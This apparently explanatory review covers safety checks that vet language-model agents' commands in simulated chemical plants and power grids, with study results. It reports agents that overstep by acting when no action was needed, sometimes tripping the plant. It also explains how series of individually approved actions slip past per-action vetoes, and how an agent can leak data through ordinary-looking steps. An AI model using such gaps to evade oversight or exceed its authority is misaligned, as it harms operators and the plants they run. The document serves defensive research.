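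The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, a setting that allows more computation before each answer. Alhazmi also tested Sonnet-5 at low effort and two models from other developers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2.

| Configuration | Episodes without a trip, of 39 | Proposals rejected by static checks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline controllers only | 24 | not applicable |
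| Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 3 |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 27 |

In one of the dangerous scenarios, an imbalance in the reactants raised the reactor pressure until the baseline tripped after about six hours. The main agent switched on the composition trims, cut production and adjusted the reactor level, and the pressure stayed below the limit for the full 48 hours. The agent kept the plant running but lost some production, because it cut the feed further than the reference controller did.

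To assess the difference between 24 and 39, Alhazmi's statistical test counts the episodes on which the two configurations differ. There are 15, all in the agent's favour. If the two were equally good, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁵, or about 0.00006. But the 15 episodes are five scenarios, each repeated three times with different measurement noise. Counting each scenario once gives 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. The agent almost certainly rescued the plant in these five scenarios, but they are weak evidence of how it would do in others.

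The plant could also survive the dangerous scenarios without a reasoning model. Alhazmi wrote a simple rule table that cuts production when the pressure becomes critical, switches on the trims and overrides when alarms persist, and adjusts the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounds. It kept the plant running as successfully as the main agent did, although it rarely identified the cause of the trouble. The dangerous scenarios mostly required switching on protective parts that the baseline had left off. Alhazmi acknowledges this and says that reasoning contributes through diagnosis, where the main agent found the cause in all 15 dangerous episodes. However, the scoring was generous, because an episode counted as correct if any diagnosis during it matched a correct label. The agents' final diagnoses were less accurate.

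The main agent failed at one task without causing a trip. When the target grade fell from 54 to 40 and nothing else was wrong, it took no action on any of the three seeds, and the product ended up 13.6 mol% from its target. The summary had left out the gap between the target and the actual grade. After Alhazmi added it, the agent corrected the grade in all nine grade-change episodes, and the average error fell from 4.8 to 0.3 mol%. A check on proposed actions can't catch this kind of failure, because the agent doesn't propose any.

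### Removing the checks

Alhazmi reran the main agent on the same 39 episodes, first without the rollout veto and then without any checks, to test whether its record depended largely on the software rejecting many bad proposals until the agent made a safe one. The plant stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes both times.

In the original runs, the veto never fired. The static checks rejected three proposals, all at or just past a limit on the action itself, such as its size. When Alhazmi removed the checks, the original three proposals went through and the plant still came to no harm.

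This answers Alhazmi's question by showing that the main agent's success came from its own decisions rather than from the checks. The original runs also give some evidence that the veto doesn't block useful actions, since it blocked none in 39 episodes.

The experiment could not measure how well the veto protects the plant. That would require knowing what share of harmful proposals it blocks, and the main agent seems to have made no proposal that would have tripped the plant. The veto had never fired, so removing it could change the outcome only if the language model answered differently the second time. Even that may have been impossible, because Alhazmi's software stores each answer and reuses it for an identical request.

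The agent also had its own simulator, and the instruction to simulate before acting, in both the runs with the veto and the runs without it. It could simulate a harmful action, see the predicted trip and drop the action before proposing it. Comparing the two sets of runs would miss any harm prevented this way, so Alhazmi would have had to remove the agent's simulator as well to find out how much forward simulation contributed.

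Only the main agent ran without checks. The static checks had rejected three of its proposals, the fewest of any agent, compared with 27 from GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 also tripped the plant twice even with the checks in place, so running it without them would have been a harder test.

Thirty-nine episodes is also a small sample for testing a safeguard against rare mistakes. An agent that tripped the plant in 7% of episodes would have about a 6% chance of completing 39 without a trip, even if the episodes were fully independent, which these were not.

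Researchers could test the check directly by submitting actions that they know will trip the simulated plant under a given disturbance and counting the vetoes. This test would not depend on the agent making mistakes. Submitting harmless and helpful actions in the same way would give the rate of false vetoes.

### The three trips

The three failed episodes are the study's best evidence about the veto, because in each one the agent's actions accompanied a trip. The check blocked none of those actions. The level in the stripper triggered all three trips, and the veto rule has no margin floor for that level.

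The first came from Sonnet-5 at low effort. The reactants became imbalanced while production was above normal, and the agent misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve. The stripper overfilled and the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. With the same disturbance and measurement noise, Sonnet-5 at high effort found the right cause, switched on the composition trims and cut production in stages, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours. The plant also trips under the baseline controllers in this scenario, so part of the problem was that the agent failed to take the corrective action needed, which a veto cannot supply.

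In the second, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a composition upset and switched on the trims. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not happened, and the setpoint changes it made in response overfilled the stripper.

The remaining trip is the most troubling, because the baseline controllers could handle the disturbance, a random variation in feed composition, without help. When GLM-5.2 first acted, the reactor pressure was normal and no variable was heading for a limit. The model diagnosed several faults at once, and over the following hours it switched on the overrides, cut production, switched on the trims and moved setpoints. The vessel levels became unstable, the stripper drained to its lower limit, and the plant tripped after 16.5 hours.

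The four versions of the agent often acted unnecessarily, usually without harm. Doing nothing was the right response in 60 episodes across all four versions. The agents acted in 42 of these, one of which ended in a trip.

The nominal model contributed to this trip because it lacked the true disturbance, a feed whose composition kept shifting. In the simulation, the controllers had to absorb only the agent's latest change, and each change looked tolerable by itself. In the plant, the changes and the disturbance together were too much for the level control.

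The horizon was also too short for simulations of the early actions to reach the trip. The agent's actions in the first 10.5 hours came more than six hours before the trip, so even an exact simulation would have stopped too soon. A longer horizon alone would not have been enough, because the plant's later path depended on actions the agent had not yet proposed.

A stricter rule might have stopped the agent at the start by requiring it to show that its action was better than holding, not merely no worse. With normal pressure and no predicted trip, an improvement would have been hard to show. But the same rule could be dangerous in the other scenarios. If the nominal model leaves out a disturbance that is about to trip the plant, it may predict that holding is safe, and the software would then reject the action that could save the plant.

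### How approved actions add up to a trip

A series of approved actions can cause a trip even when the model is exact. Suppose a vessel's level is steady at 50%, the trip is at 0%, and Alhazmi's rule applies with its six-hour horizon. The agent makes three changes, each draining the vessel a little faster.

| Time of action | Level | New drain rate | Prediction under the action | Prediction under holding | Result |
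|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 h | 50% | 4 points/h | 26% after 6 h | 50% after 6 h | passes |
| 4 h | 34% | 5.5 points/h | 1% after 6 h | 10% after 6 h | passes |
| 6 h | 23% | 5.6 points/h | trip in 4.11 h | trip in 4.18 h | passes |

The vessel trips about 10 hours after the first action. The third action passes because it brings the trip forward by only about four and a half minutes, and the rule allows six.

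The check is weak because the hold action keeps the present settings, which by the sixth hour include the agent's two earlier changes. The software is therefore comparing the third action with a vessel that the agent has already put on course for a trip. If it compared the action with a vessel that the agent had never touched, still steady at 50%, it would reject the action immediately. The vessel will trip even if the agent does nothing after the second change, and the check never rejects doing nothing.

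A similar problem occurs with software agents. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) defines safety drift as a sequence of actions that each look safe in their immediate context but together cause a violation. In one example, an agent leaks data by reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing it outside the organisation, although each step is ordinary on its own.

Their monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It uses past runs to estimate the probability of a violation within the next few steps. In 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of the runs that ended in a violation and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe ones. A language model that judged each action without seeing earlier ones detected 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. Showing it the last three actions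 raised detection only to 57.9% and increased false alarms to 47.1%. The comparison favours the monitor, because largely the same rules are used to label violations and to produce the monitor's record. The results still suggest that adding a few recent actions does little to fix a check that judges one action at a time.

The method doesn't carry over directly to a plant. The exposure in Dhodapkar and Pishori's record never falls, because a software agent can't undo having read a file, but a drained vessel can fill again. A rollout also partly reflects earlier actions already, because it starts from a state they helped produce. However, it doesn't record how much the agent has contributed to the plant's problems, and it can't predict the agent's next actions.

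Timing is a further difficulty. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of tests for monitors of software agents, criticises existing checks on whole sequences of actions because they usually give a verdict after the sequence has ended. It marks the first visible sign of risk in each sequence and the later point at which continuing would cause irreversible harm, and credits monitors that step in between the two. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guard that can pass an action, block it or, as a middle option, interrupt the agent when risk has built up over several steps. A similar guard in Alhazmi's plant might have suspended GLM-5.2's authority after several changes that the plant had shown no sign of needing.

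Alhazmi treats the missed trips as the expected behaviour of an operator's simulator and accepts that they would persist in a real plant. The study offers no formal guarantee, and the safety instrumented system stays in place to shut the plant down when the check fails. Alhazmi also argues that a human operator's familiarity with a particular plant is most valuable where the plant differs from its model. Alhazmi proposes verifying the plant's path as it develops, as well as each separate action, but didn't build such a check in the study.

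Some parts of a check on the whole path already exist. The software compares the plant's recent behaviour with the nominal model and flags whether the agent's past actions have had their predicted effect. It gives both results to the agent, but the veto rule uses neither. A check on the whole path could refuse further changes, or call a person, once the plant stops following the predictions. Choosing when to do so would be hard, because any disturbance missing from the model makes the plant depart from the predictions, whether or not the agent has done anything wrong. A check that stopped the agent at the first departure would also stop it in the five scenarios where the plant needed its help.

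## Five checks compared on a reactor and distillation column

Alhazmi's main agent proposed so few harmful actions that the experiment could not show how well a veto protects a plant. In November 2026, Vyas and Mercangöz reported tests with weaker agents, which did propose harmful actions. They compared five arrangements: no check, a second language model acting as judge, a digital twin, a set of written rules, and the same rules followed by a rollout. When the agent could act every five minutes, the plant stopped in nine of 20 fault scenarios without a check and in five with the twin. When the agent acted only on new events, the twin made almost no difference.

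### The plant and its interlocks

In the simulated acetone plant, isopropanol flows into a heated reactor, where about 70% of it turns into acetone and hydrogen. The hydrogen leaves through a vent, and the liquid goes to a distillation column with ten trays. Vapour rich in acetone rises to the top of the column, and a condenser turns it into liquid, which collects in the reflux drum. One pump returns part of this liquid to the column as reflux, which keeps the top cool and the acetone pure. Another pump sends the rest away as product. At the bottom, a reboiler boils off the remaining acetone, and a third pump removes the isopropanol.

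The plant is hypothetical. Industrial plants run this reaction in gas at much higher temperatures, so Vyas and Mercangöz changed the reaction rate to make it work in a liquid at about 63 °C. The connections between the units matter more for the experiment than the chemistry, because a problem in one unit often causes a trip at another. If the feed pump fails and nobody responds, the plant trips 71 minutes later because the reflux drum has run low.

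The safety instrumented system has 11 interlocks, each an automatic rule that overrides the controllers when a variable crosses a threshold. Five of them act without stopping the whole plant. For example, one cuts the reactor's heating and starts emergency cooling at 75 °C. The other six stop the plant:

| Variable | Value that stops the plant |
|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | 4.35 bar or more |
| Column pressure | 1.35 bar or more |
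| Liquid in the reflux drum | 10.59 kmol or less |
| Liquid in the reflux drum | 45.37 kmol or more |
| Liquid in the reboiler | 51.76 kmol or more |
| Liquid on the bottom tray | 0.30 kmol or less |

A kilomole (kmol) is a fixed number of molecules, and one kmol of acetone weighs 58 kg. As in the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the interlocks act on the true values.

### Twenty fault scenarios

The scenarios draw on ten faults. Four are pump failures, each with a standby pump available. The others are a restricted reactor outlet, a hydrogen vent that loses capacity, a heater stuck at full power, a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar low, a condenser that loses most of its cooling, and a leak in the reflux drum. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two, and three have three.

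The first fault always begins ten minutes into the simulation. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios end with the plant stopped. The earliest trip comes at 16.9 minutes, after the reflux pump fails, and the latest at 197.5 minutes, from the faulty pressure sensor. Vyas and Mercangöz eventually repair every fault, but in those 18 scenarios the repair comes at least ten minutes after the plant would have tripped without an agent, so an agent can't succeed just by waiting.

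A statistical monitor compares 34 measurements and eight controller outputs with their normal pattern. When they deviate from it, a diagnosis step ranks the likely faults, and the agent proposes up to three commands. A rule-based version of the diagnosis step ranked a real fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios and in the top three in all 20.

The study also scores each run in dollars, assuming each stop costs $20,000. Stops account for $360,000 of the $399,080 that the faults cost without an agent, so the savings mostly reflect the number of stops avoided.

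### The judge and the written rules

In every arrangement, software first tests whether a command exists and its value is in range. With no further check, the first proposal that passes goes to the plant.

The judge is a second call to the same language model. It takes the proposal, the measurements and the diagnosis as input and assesses, without running a simulation, whether the action suits the suspected fault, moves the plant in the right direction and keeps it away from its limits.

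A judge of this kind is likely to share the agent's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Extra judges add less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes the ten worth roughly

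10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. Both studies compared different models. Two calls to the same model probably have even more errors in common.

The written rules come from ADMITBench, the framework of Misra and colleagues, a group that includes both Vyas and Mercangöz. The agent has to submit a record with each action, and the record passes through a series of gates:

- T0 tests whether the record is complete and refers to things that exist.
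- T1 tests whether trusted measurements support the action. The language model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence.
- T2 tests whether the record names the hazard that the action addresses.
- T3 tests whether the agent has the authority to take the action in the plant's present condition, and whether it followed the written procedure.
- T4, which only one of the five arrangements includes, runs the model forward.

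Failing any one requirement rules an action out. Before changing a setpoint, for example, the agent must confirm that the controller is in automatic mode and that its measurement is sound. Before opening the reactor's blowdown valve, it needs evidence of high pressure and a plan for recovery. The full framework also ranks passing actions by usefulness and keeps an audit trail.

Gates T0 to T3 are quick and always give the same verdict on the same record. But engineers write the rules for each plant, and Misra and colleagues warn that a missing procedure or a wrong limit will produce misleading verdicts. The rules file for the acetone plant also contains the 20 test cases, which may have given the gates an advantage.

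In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz submitted actions they had designed to be inadmissible. The gates blocked them in 12 of 20 cases: four for trying to bypass a protective function, six for lacking evidence and two for skipping steps of a procedure. These blocks were all for breaches of written rules, so they are little evidence of whether the gates would stop an action that follows the rules but does physical harm. Alhazmi's study had no direct test of this kind.

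### How the twin ranks actions

The twin compares a 30-minute rollout of the proposed action with one of the hold action.

A proposal passes outright only if the model predicts a full recovery, which is a much higher standard than avoiding a trip. The alarms and pump failures that prompted the decision must clear, the monitor's statistics must return to normal, and both conditions must last at least two minutes. The rollout also must not cross a protective limit or set off a new serious alarm.

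If none of the agent's proposals (up to four) meets it, the software ranks them against holding. It compares them on these points, in this order:

1. No trip is better than a trip.
2. A later trip is better than an earlier one.
3. Fewer unmet recovery targets are better.
4. Less time outside the acceptable operating region is better.
5. A smaller departure from the normal statistical pattern is better.

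Each point matters only if the candidates tie on all the points above it. Suppose the rollouts give these results:

| Candidate | Trip within 30 minutes | Unmet targets | Time outside acceptable region | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | none | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| Proposal B | none | 2 | 10% | 2 |
| Proposal C | at 26 minutes | 2 | 40% | 3 |
| Hold | at 20 minutes | 3 | 70% | 4 |

The software ranks proposals first by the number of unmet targets, so A wins even though it keeps the plant outside the acceptable region six times as long as B. Because A also beats holding, the software sends it to the plant and schedules another decision ten minutes later. If C were the only proposal, the software would send C, and the agent would gain six minutes. If no proposal beats holding, the software sends no new command.

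The judge and the gates have no such fallback. When they have rejected every attempt, the agent does nothing.

The fallback was essential because, in the tests where the agent could act every five minutes, the first proposal met the full-recovery standard in only 3% of the twin's decisions. The twin was mostly selecting the best of several imperfect actions, rather than vetoing actions as in Alhazmi's design.

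### The rollout gate

Gate T4 also runs the model for 30 minutes, but it applies a different rule. It first converts each variable's distance from its limit into a common scale. If s is the variable's value, n its normal value and L its limit, the margin is

(L − s) / (L − n) for an upper limit, and

(s − L) / (n − L) for a lower limit.

The margin is 1 at normal operation and 0 at the limit. T4 finds the smallest margin that any variable reaches at any time in the rollout. It rejects the action if the rollout crosses a limit, or if

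smallest margin under the action < smallest margin under holding − 0.2.

The reactor pressure is normally 3.0 bar, and the interlock at 4.00 bar serves as its limit. If pressure is the variable closest to its limit in both rollouts, and holding keeps it at 3.0 bar, the margin for holding is 1. An action that raises the pressure to 3.15 bar leaves a margin of 0.85 and passes. One that raises it to 3.3 bar leaves 0.7 and fails, although the pressure is still far from the limit.

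T4 and the twin's rule can give opposite results from the same rollout because T4 tests whether an action does too much damage, while the twin's rule tests whether it helps enough.

| Predicted result of the action | Twin's rule | T4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as holding, no trip | does not send it | passes it |
| Slightly better than holding, no trip | can send it as the best available | passes it |
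| Trip at 26 minutes, when holding trips at 20 | can send it as the best available | rejects it |

In the last row, T4 blocks an action that would give the operator more time, because it rejects every action whose rollout crosses a limit, even if holding would cross it sooner.

### How often the plant stopped

Vyas and Mercangöz tested the arrangements under two schedules. In the repeated-decision protocol, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault persisted. In the event-driven protocol, it got one decision per fault episode, plus another if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. The event-driven protocol also used the rule-based diagnosis and gave the agent clearer feedback on rejected proposals, so a difference in results between the two schedules could come from any of these changes.

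The four language models were small and far less capable than the strongest available in late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano ran under both schedules. Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, which have about eight, seven and three billion parameters, ran only under the event-driven schedule. The table shows in how many of the 20 scenarios the plant stopped. Without any agent, it stopped in 18.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, event-driven | Qwen3 8B, event-driven | Mistral 7B, event-driven | Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven |
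|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Gates T0–T3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Gates T0–T4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Even without a check, using any of the agents gave better results than using none. Most of the improvement came from a simple action, starting the standby pump when a pump failed.

The twin helped most when the agent made repeated decisions and so had many chances to do harm. In one scenario, the hydrogen vent lost capacity. Without a check, the agent kept cutting the feed and changing the pressure setpoint until the reflux drum ran low. The plant tripped at about 237 minutes, about 50 minutes after the vent had recovered. With the judge, the plant tripped in much the same way at 246 minutes. With the twin, the agent kept the plant running.

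Under the event-driven schedule, there was less for a check to prevent. Most of the arrangements failed in each of seven scenarios, four with a failing condenser and three with a leaking drum. These scenarios probably account for most of the sevens in the table. For the condenser failures, Vyas and Mercangöz tried a range of permitted actions one at a time and found none that kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but a check can only choose among the actions an agent proposes.

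The written rules produced the largest improvement, cutting Llama's stops from 13 to seven, while the twin cut them only to 12. In the four scenarios with a single pump failure, Llama issued no command when it ran without a check, but with gates T0 to T3 it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Because a veto can't make an agent act, the improvement probably came from other parts of the arrangement, such as the structured record that the agent had to fill in and the feedback it got when the record was wrong.

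Adding the rollout gate to the rules did not help overall. Stops rose in three of the five columns, fell in one and stayed the same in one. This could be partly because T4 rejects actions that only delay a trip, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The judge had the worst results. For Llama, and for GPT-5 nano under repeated decisions, the plant stopped more often with the judge than with no check. Vyas and Mercangöz report that the judge approved some proposals that led to trips and rejected others that could have saved the plant.

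### The leaking drum

One scenario shows what a rollout can catch. In normal operation, about 153 kmol of liquid enters the reflux drum each hour; 80 kmol returns to the column as reflux and 73 kmol leaves as product. Ten minutes into the simulation, the drum starts to leak 100 kmol an hour.

As the level falls, the drum's level controller reduces the product flow. Even if it stops that flow entirely, the drum still loses about

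100 − 73 = 27 kmol an hour,

assuming that the other flows stay normal. Without an agent, the plant trips at about 46 minutes.

The unchecked agent lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. This brought the target closer to the falling level, so the controller no longer held back the product. With the product flowing at its normal rate, the drum lost the full 100 kmol an hour, almost four times as much. The plant tripped at about 23 minutes, 13 minutes after the leak began.

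The command was valid by any static test, because the agent was allowed to change the drum's setpoint and the lowest permitted value, 16 kmol, was well above the trip at 10.59 kmol. The harm came from how the level controller reacted during a leak, which only a prediction of the plant's behaviour would reveal.

With the twin, the agent cut the plant's feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The column then needed less reflux, so less liquid left the drum, and the drum's level stayed above the trip until the leak ended.

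The 30-minute horizon was long enough to catch the harmful action but perhaps not to show the danger of doing nothing. If the monitor detected the leak within about six minutes, the first rollout of the hold action ended before the trip at 46 minutes. The twin's recovery targets help because an action that clears an alarm can be judged better than holding even if neither rollout contains a trip. They matter more for slow faults, such as the failing vent, where the trip comes almost three hours after the fault begins.

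Giving the agent more information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz reran six failed scenarios with extra material in the instructions, including an operating manual and process descriptions. In several trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still proposed more reflux while the drum was draining.

### False vetoes in a test with more runs

Many of the rejected first proposals were partial remedies that the fallback could still send, so their low pass rate is not a rate of false vetoes. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows more clearly how a rollout check can block too much. In this separate experiment, a language model chose the purity setpoints of a simulated distillation column, with ten random seeds for each condition. The check copies the plant, runs the copy forward for 30 minutes and tests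 the result against nine fixed limits. If the action fails, the software keeps the last setpoints that passed.

The check intervened 590 times in the main statistical test. In 534 of these cases, the column's target purity was exactly at a safety limit, so even normal operation could count as a violation. Early in the testing, errors of about one part in 100 million in the simulator's arithmetic were enough to fail a column that was exactly on target, so Rosenthal had to add a small tolerance. The check also corrected 318 actively harmful proposals, some of which are probably among the 534. To prevent false vetoes, engineers have to leave some room between the plant's targets and its safety limits.

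The check also could not make the agent a good controller. At one operating point, it cut the worst accumulated error in purity from about 11.5 to 0.77, compared with about 0.38 for conventional model predictive control. The large errors occurred because the agent abandoned its purity targets, and a one-line change to its instructions stopped it from doing so.

### The cost of simulation

Simulation took up most of the decision time with the twin, including 117 of 147 minutes for GPT-5 nano. Under the event-driven schedule, this agent averaged 8 seconds per decision with no check, 20 with the judge, 28 with gates T0 to T3, 99 with T4 added and 118 with the twin.

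Each rollout solves the plant's 113 equations at least every tenth of a minute, so simulating 30 minutes takes at least 300 steps. A decision with four proposals needs five rollouts, including one for holding. Checking proposals against written rules requires no simulation, so an agent can make many more attempts. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting attempts by how often the same kind of failure recurs, rather than by a fixed number, so that an agent stops early if it keeps repeating a mistake.

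Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during every decision, so this delay did not affect the results. When the reflux pump fails, the plant trips in 6.9 minutes. The monitor took two minutes to confirm this fault in a separate test, which leaves about 290 seconds to respond. An average decision with the twin took Qwen 336 seconds and Mistral 405 on the study's computer, so at that pace an unpaused plant would have tripped before the command to start the standby pump arrived. GPT-5 nano would have been in time. Nobody can pause the process in laboratory experiments with real equipment, so those experiments have to deal with this delay.

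### One run of each combination

The campaign had 500 runs, but each combination of model, schedule, check and scenario ran only once. The drop from nine stops to five with the twin is therefore weak evidence that the twin helps. Even if it prevented four stops and added none, chance would produce a split that uneven with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or about 0.13. For Llama, the written rules cut stops from 13 to seven. If they added no stops, the corresponding probability could be as low as 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.

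An earlier study from the same group, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), shows how much identical runs can vary. It tested an agent with a simulation check on a stirred-tank reactor, ten times for each fault. When the cooling system became fouled, the agent succeeded in eight of ten runs with one small language model and nine with another. When a cooling valve stuck almost closed, it succeeded in all ten runs with the first model but only four with the second. A single run with the second model could easily have made it look more or less reliable than it was.

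The arrangements differ in more than their checks. The gated versions used a language model to plan, which the others may not have done, and each had its own kind of feedback and its own fallback. The table therefore compares whole systems and doesn't show how much of a difference comes from the rollout or the rules themselves.

### Why the matched twin makes this a favourable test

The matched twin in these experiments simulated every active fault at its true size, regardless of the diagnosis. For example, when the drum leaked 100 kmol an hour, the twin's drum leaked at the same rate.

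Engineers at a real plant would have to put the fault into the model themselves, based only on the diagnosis. In these scenarios, the fault that the rule-based diagnosis ranked first wasn't there in six of 20 cases. *From Detection to Action* acknowledges that a twin can test actions only against faults that someone has already modelled. For plants that differ from their models, it recommends checks that allow for uncertainty, for example by using ranges instead of single predictions.

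The twin's clearest success, the leaking drum, depends heavily on this advantage. In a nominal model without the leak, lowering the setpoint would bring the drum to a new level of at least 16 kmol and hold it there, safely above the trip. A check like Alhazmi's, which has no margin floor for levels, would probably have passed the action that halved the time to the trip.

An exact model also avoids the selection effect described earlier, in which the action that looks best tends to be one the model overrates. With an imperfect model, the twin's ranking would make this effect worse because it puts avoiding a trip before everything else. If the model wrongly predicted that a proposal would avoid a trip, that proposal would rank above every proposal it correctly predicted would cause one.

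Gates T0 to T3 do not depend on a dynamic model, so model error would not affect them, although they would still need sound measurements and rules. The twin's results are probably close to the best it could achieve with these agents, this horizon and this ranking. Even with a perfect model, it made almost no difference under the event-driven schedule, and there is little reason to expect more from an imperfect one. This experiment could not measure how much a wrong model would worsen results under repeated decisions, but a study of an AI agent on a power grid did.

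## An AI agent on a power grid whose model is wrong

The twin in the acetone-plant tests matched the plant exactly. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested the same kind of check with both a correct model and a deliberately wrong one. The check stopped every harmful action when the model was correct, but let 30% through when the grid's lines could carry 20% less power than the model assumed.

### Line ratings and overloads

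A transmission line heats up as it carries power, and a line that gets too hot sags and can be damaged. Its rating is the most power it can safely carry, and a flow above the rating is an overload. A short overload does little harm because metal takes time to heat up, but if the overload lasts, protective equipment disconnects, or trips, the line. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated grid in which a line trips after more than three consecutive five-minute steps above its rating, or at once if the flow exceeds twice the rating. When a line trips, the power it was carrying shifts to other lines, which may then overload and trip too.

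Engineers calculate a line's rating from assumptions about the weather, since wind and cold air cool the line. FERC's *Docket No. RM20-16*, a summary of a rule from the US energy regulator, explains that many ratings assume conditions like a hot summer day and stay fixed for a season or longer. Most of the time the line could carry more than its rating, but sometimes the fixed rating is too high, and a safety check that relies on it could approve an action that overloads the line.

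In *Uncertainty Assessment of Dynamic Thermal Line Rating for Operational Use*, Rashkovska, Jančič and colleagues (2022) used weather data to calculate the current that a Slovenian line could carry with 99% confidence. For 5.21% of the time, that current was below the line's fixed limit of 645 amperes.

### Simulating a grid action

Operators can relieve an overload by changing how much each generator produces (redispatch) or by switching lines to reroute power. They already simulate such changes before making them. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), experts propose a new arrangement of switches and a power-flow calculation tests it. In Germany, finding an arrangement by hand takes around 45 minutes. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch operator TenneT that suggests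 arrangements and screens them with fast calculations.

AI agents also simulated actions before taking them in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which ran every year from 2019 to 2023 according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Agents had to keep a simulated grid supplied, and the competition software, Grid2Op, let them first test an action on a forecast of the grid. In 2020 the ten best teams on both tracks all used this simulate function, and Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* that even agents trained by reinforcement learning used it to choose among their own best proposals. The forecasts could not include sudden line outages. A 2026 benchmark, *MARL2Grid-TR* by Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, extends the problem to several agents that share control of a grid. In a 2026 successor to the competitions,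 the controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared each candidate action with doing nothing over the next ten minutes and completed 189 of 208 final scenarios. Its simulations also ignored unannounced outages. It succeeded partly because it kept a few lines disconnected on purpose, since the benchmark's simulated opponent never attacks a region where one of the lines it could target is already out of service.

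### How the guard decides

In the competitions, the agent could use simulation as it liked. Rafy's guard sits between the agent and the grid, and every command the agent sends must pass through it. The agent can redispatch a generator, open a line, cut supply to some customers, or do nothing. Static checks first test whether the command has the right form and refers to existing equipment.

The guard then applies the command to a copy of the grid's present state and calculates a DC power flow. Despite its name, this is a simplified calculation for ordinary alternating-current grids. It gives each bus, meaning a point where lines, generators and customers connect, an electrical angle θ. A line between buses 1 and 2 carries

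b × (θ₁ − θ₂),

where b measures how easily the line carries power. The flows out of each bus must add up to the power generated there minus the power used there. These conditions give one linear equation per bus, and solving them gives the flow on every line.

Suppose two parallel lines connect a power station to a town, with values of b in the ratio 3 to 2. Both lines have the same angle difference, so if the station sends 100 megawatts (MW), the first line carries 60 MW and the second 40 MW. If the agent opens the first line, the second carries all 100 MW. If the second line is rated for 80 MW, the power-flow calculation shows an overload.

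The guard releases a command only if, in the model, the grid stays connected, every line stays within its rating and every generator within its limits, and power cuts to customers stay within a set limit. Otherwise, it blocks the command, lists the limits the action would break, and refers the decision to a person.

Unlike the chemical-plant checks, the guard has no time horizon and does not compare the action with holding the current settings. It calculates only how the flows would settle after the action, so it vetoes a redispatch that would bring a line from 120% of its rating down to 105%. The tests with a wrong model exclude cases where the grid starts outside its limits, so they cannot show how often this would happen.

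A DC power flow also leaves out voltages and energy losses, which a full AC power flow includes. The guard would therefore approve an action that kept every line within its rating but pushed the voltage too high.

### Results with a correct model

Rafy used the IEEE 14-bus network, a standard test case with five generators and 20 branches, and varied customer demand at random. The case has no suitable line ratings, so Rafy set each line's rating at 1.35 times its normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher.

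A random program, rather than a language model, stood in for the agent. It chose a harmful action with a fixed probability of 84% in 500 trials that represented a manipulated agent and 6% in another 500. The experiment therefore tests the guard and doesn't measure how easily someone could manipulate an agent.

An oracle, a separate program that scores the decisions, labelled each action safe or harmful. Rafy ran the same proposals through three simpler arrangements for comparison. One released everything, one applied only the static checks, and one searched the agent's text for obvious signs of manipulation.

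| Arrangement | Harmful actions released, manipulated agent (500 trials) | Harmful actions released, all 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 421 | 461 |
| Static checks | 421 | 461 |
| Text filter | 210 | 250 |
| Power-flow guard | 0 | 0 |

None of the four blocked a safe action. The static checks stopped nothing because every harmful command was properly formed. The guard made 95% of its decisions in less than half a millisecond each, so the simulation takes almost no time for a network this small.

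However, the zero was certain in advance. In this experiment the oracle used the same equations, loads and ratings as the guard, so their outputs could differ only if the software had a bug. Rafy acknowledges this and treats the result as a test of the program. The comparison with the other arrangements is more informative because it shows how much physical harm a check can miss if it covers only the form or wording of a command.

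### Results with a wrong model

In the second experiment, Rafy left the guard's model unchanged and changed the values the oracle used. The oracle then represented the real grid, and the guard's nominal model was wrong by a known amount.

In one set of tests, the guard had wrong load measurements. The true load at each bus was

measured load × (1 + u),

with a separate random u for each bus, anywhere between −δ and +δ. In the other set, the guard had wrong line ratings. The true rating of every line was

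modelled rating × (1 − δ).

The table gives the false passes as a share of the actions that were truly harmful.

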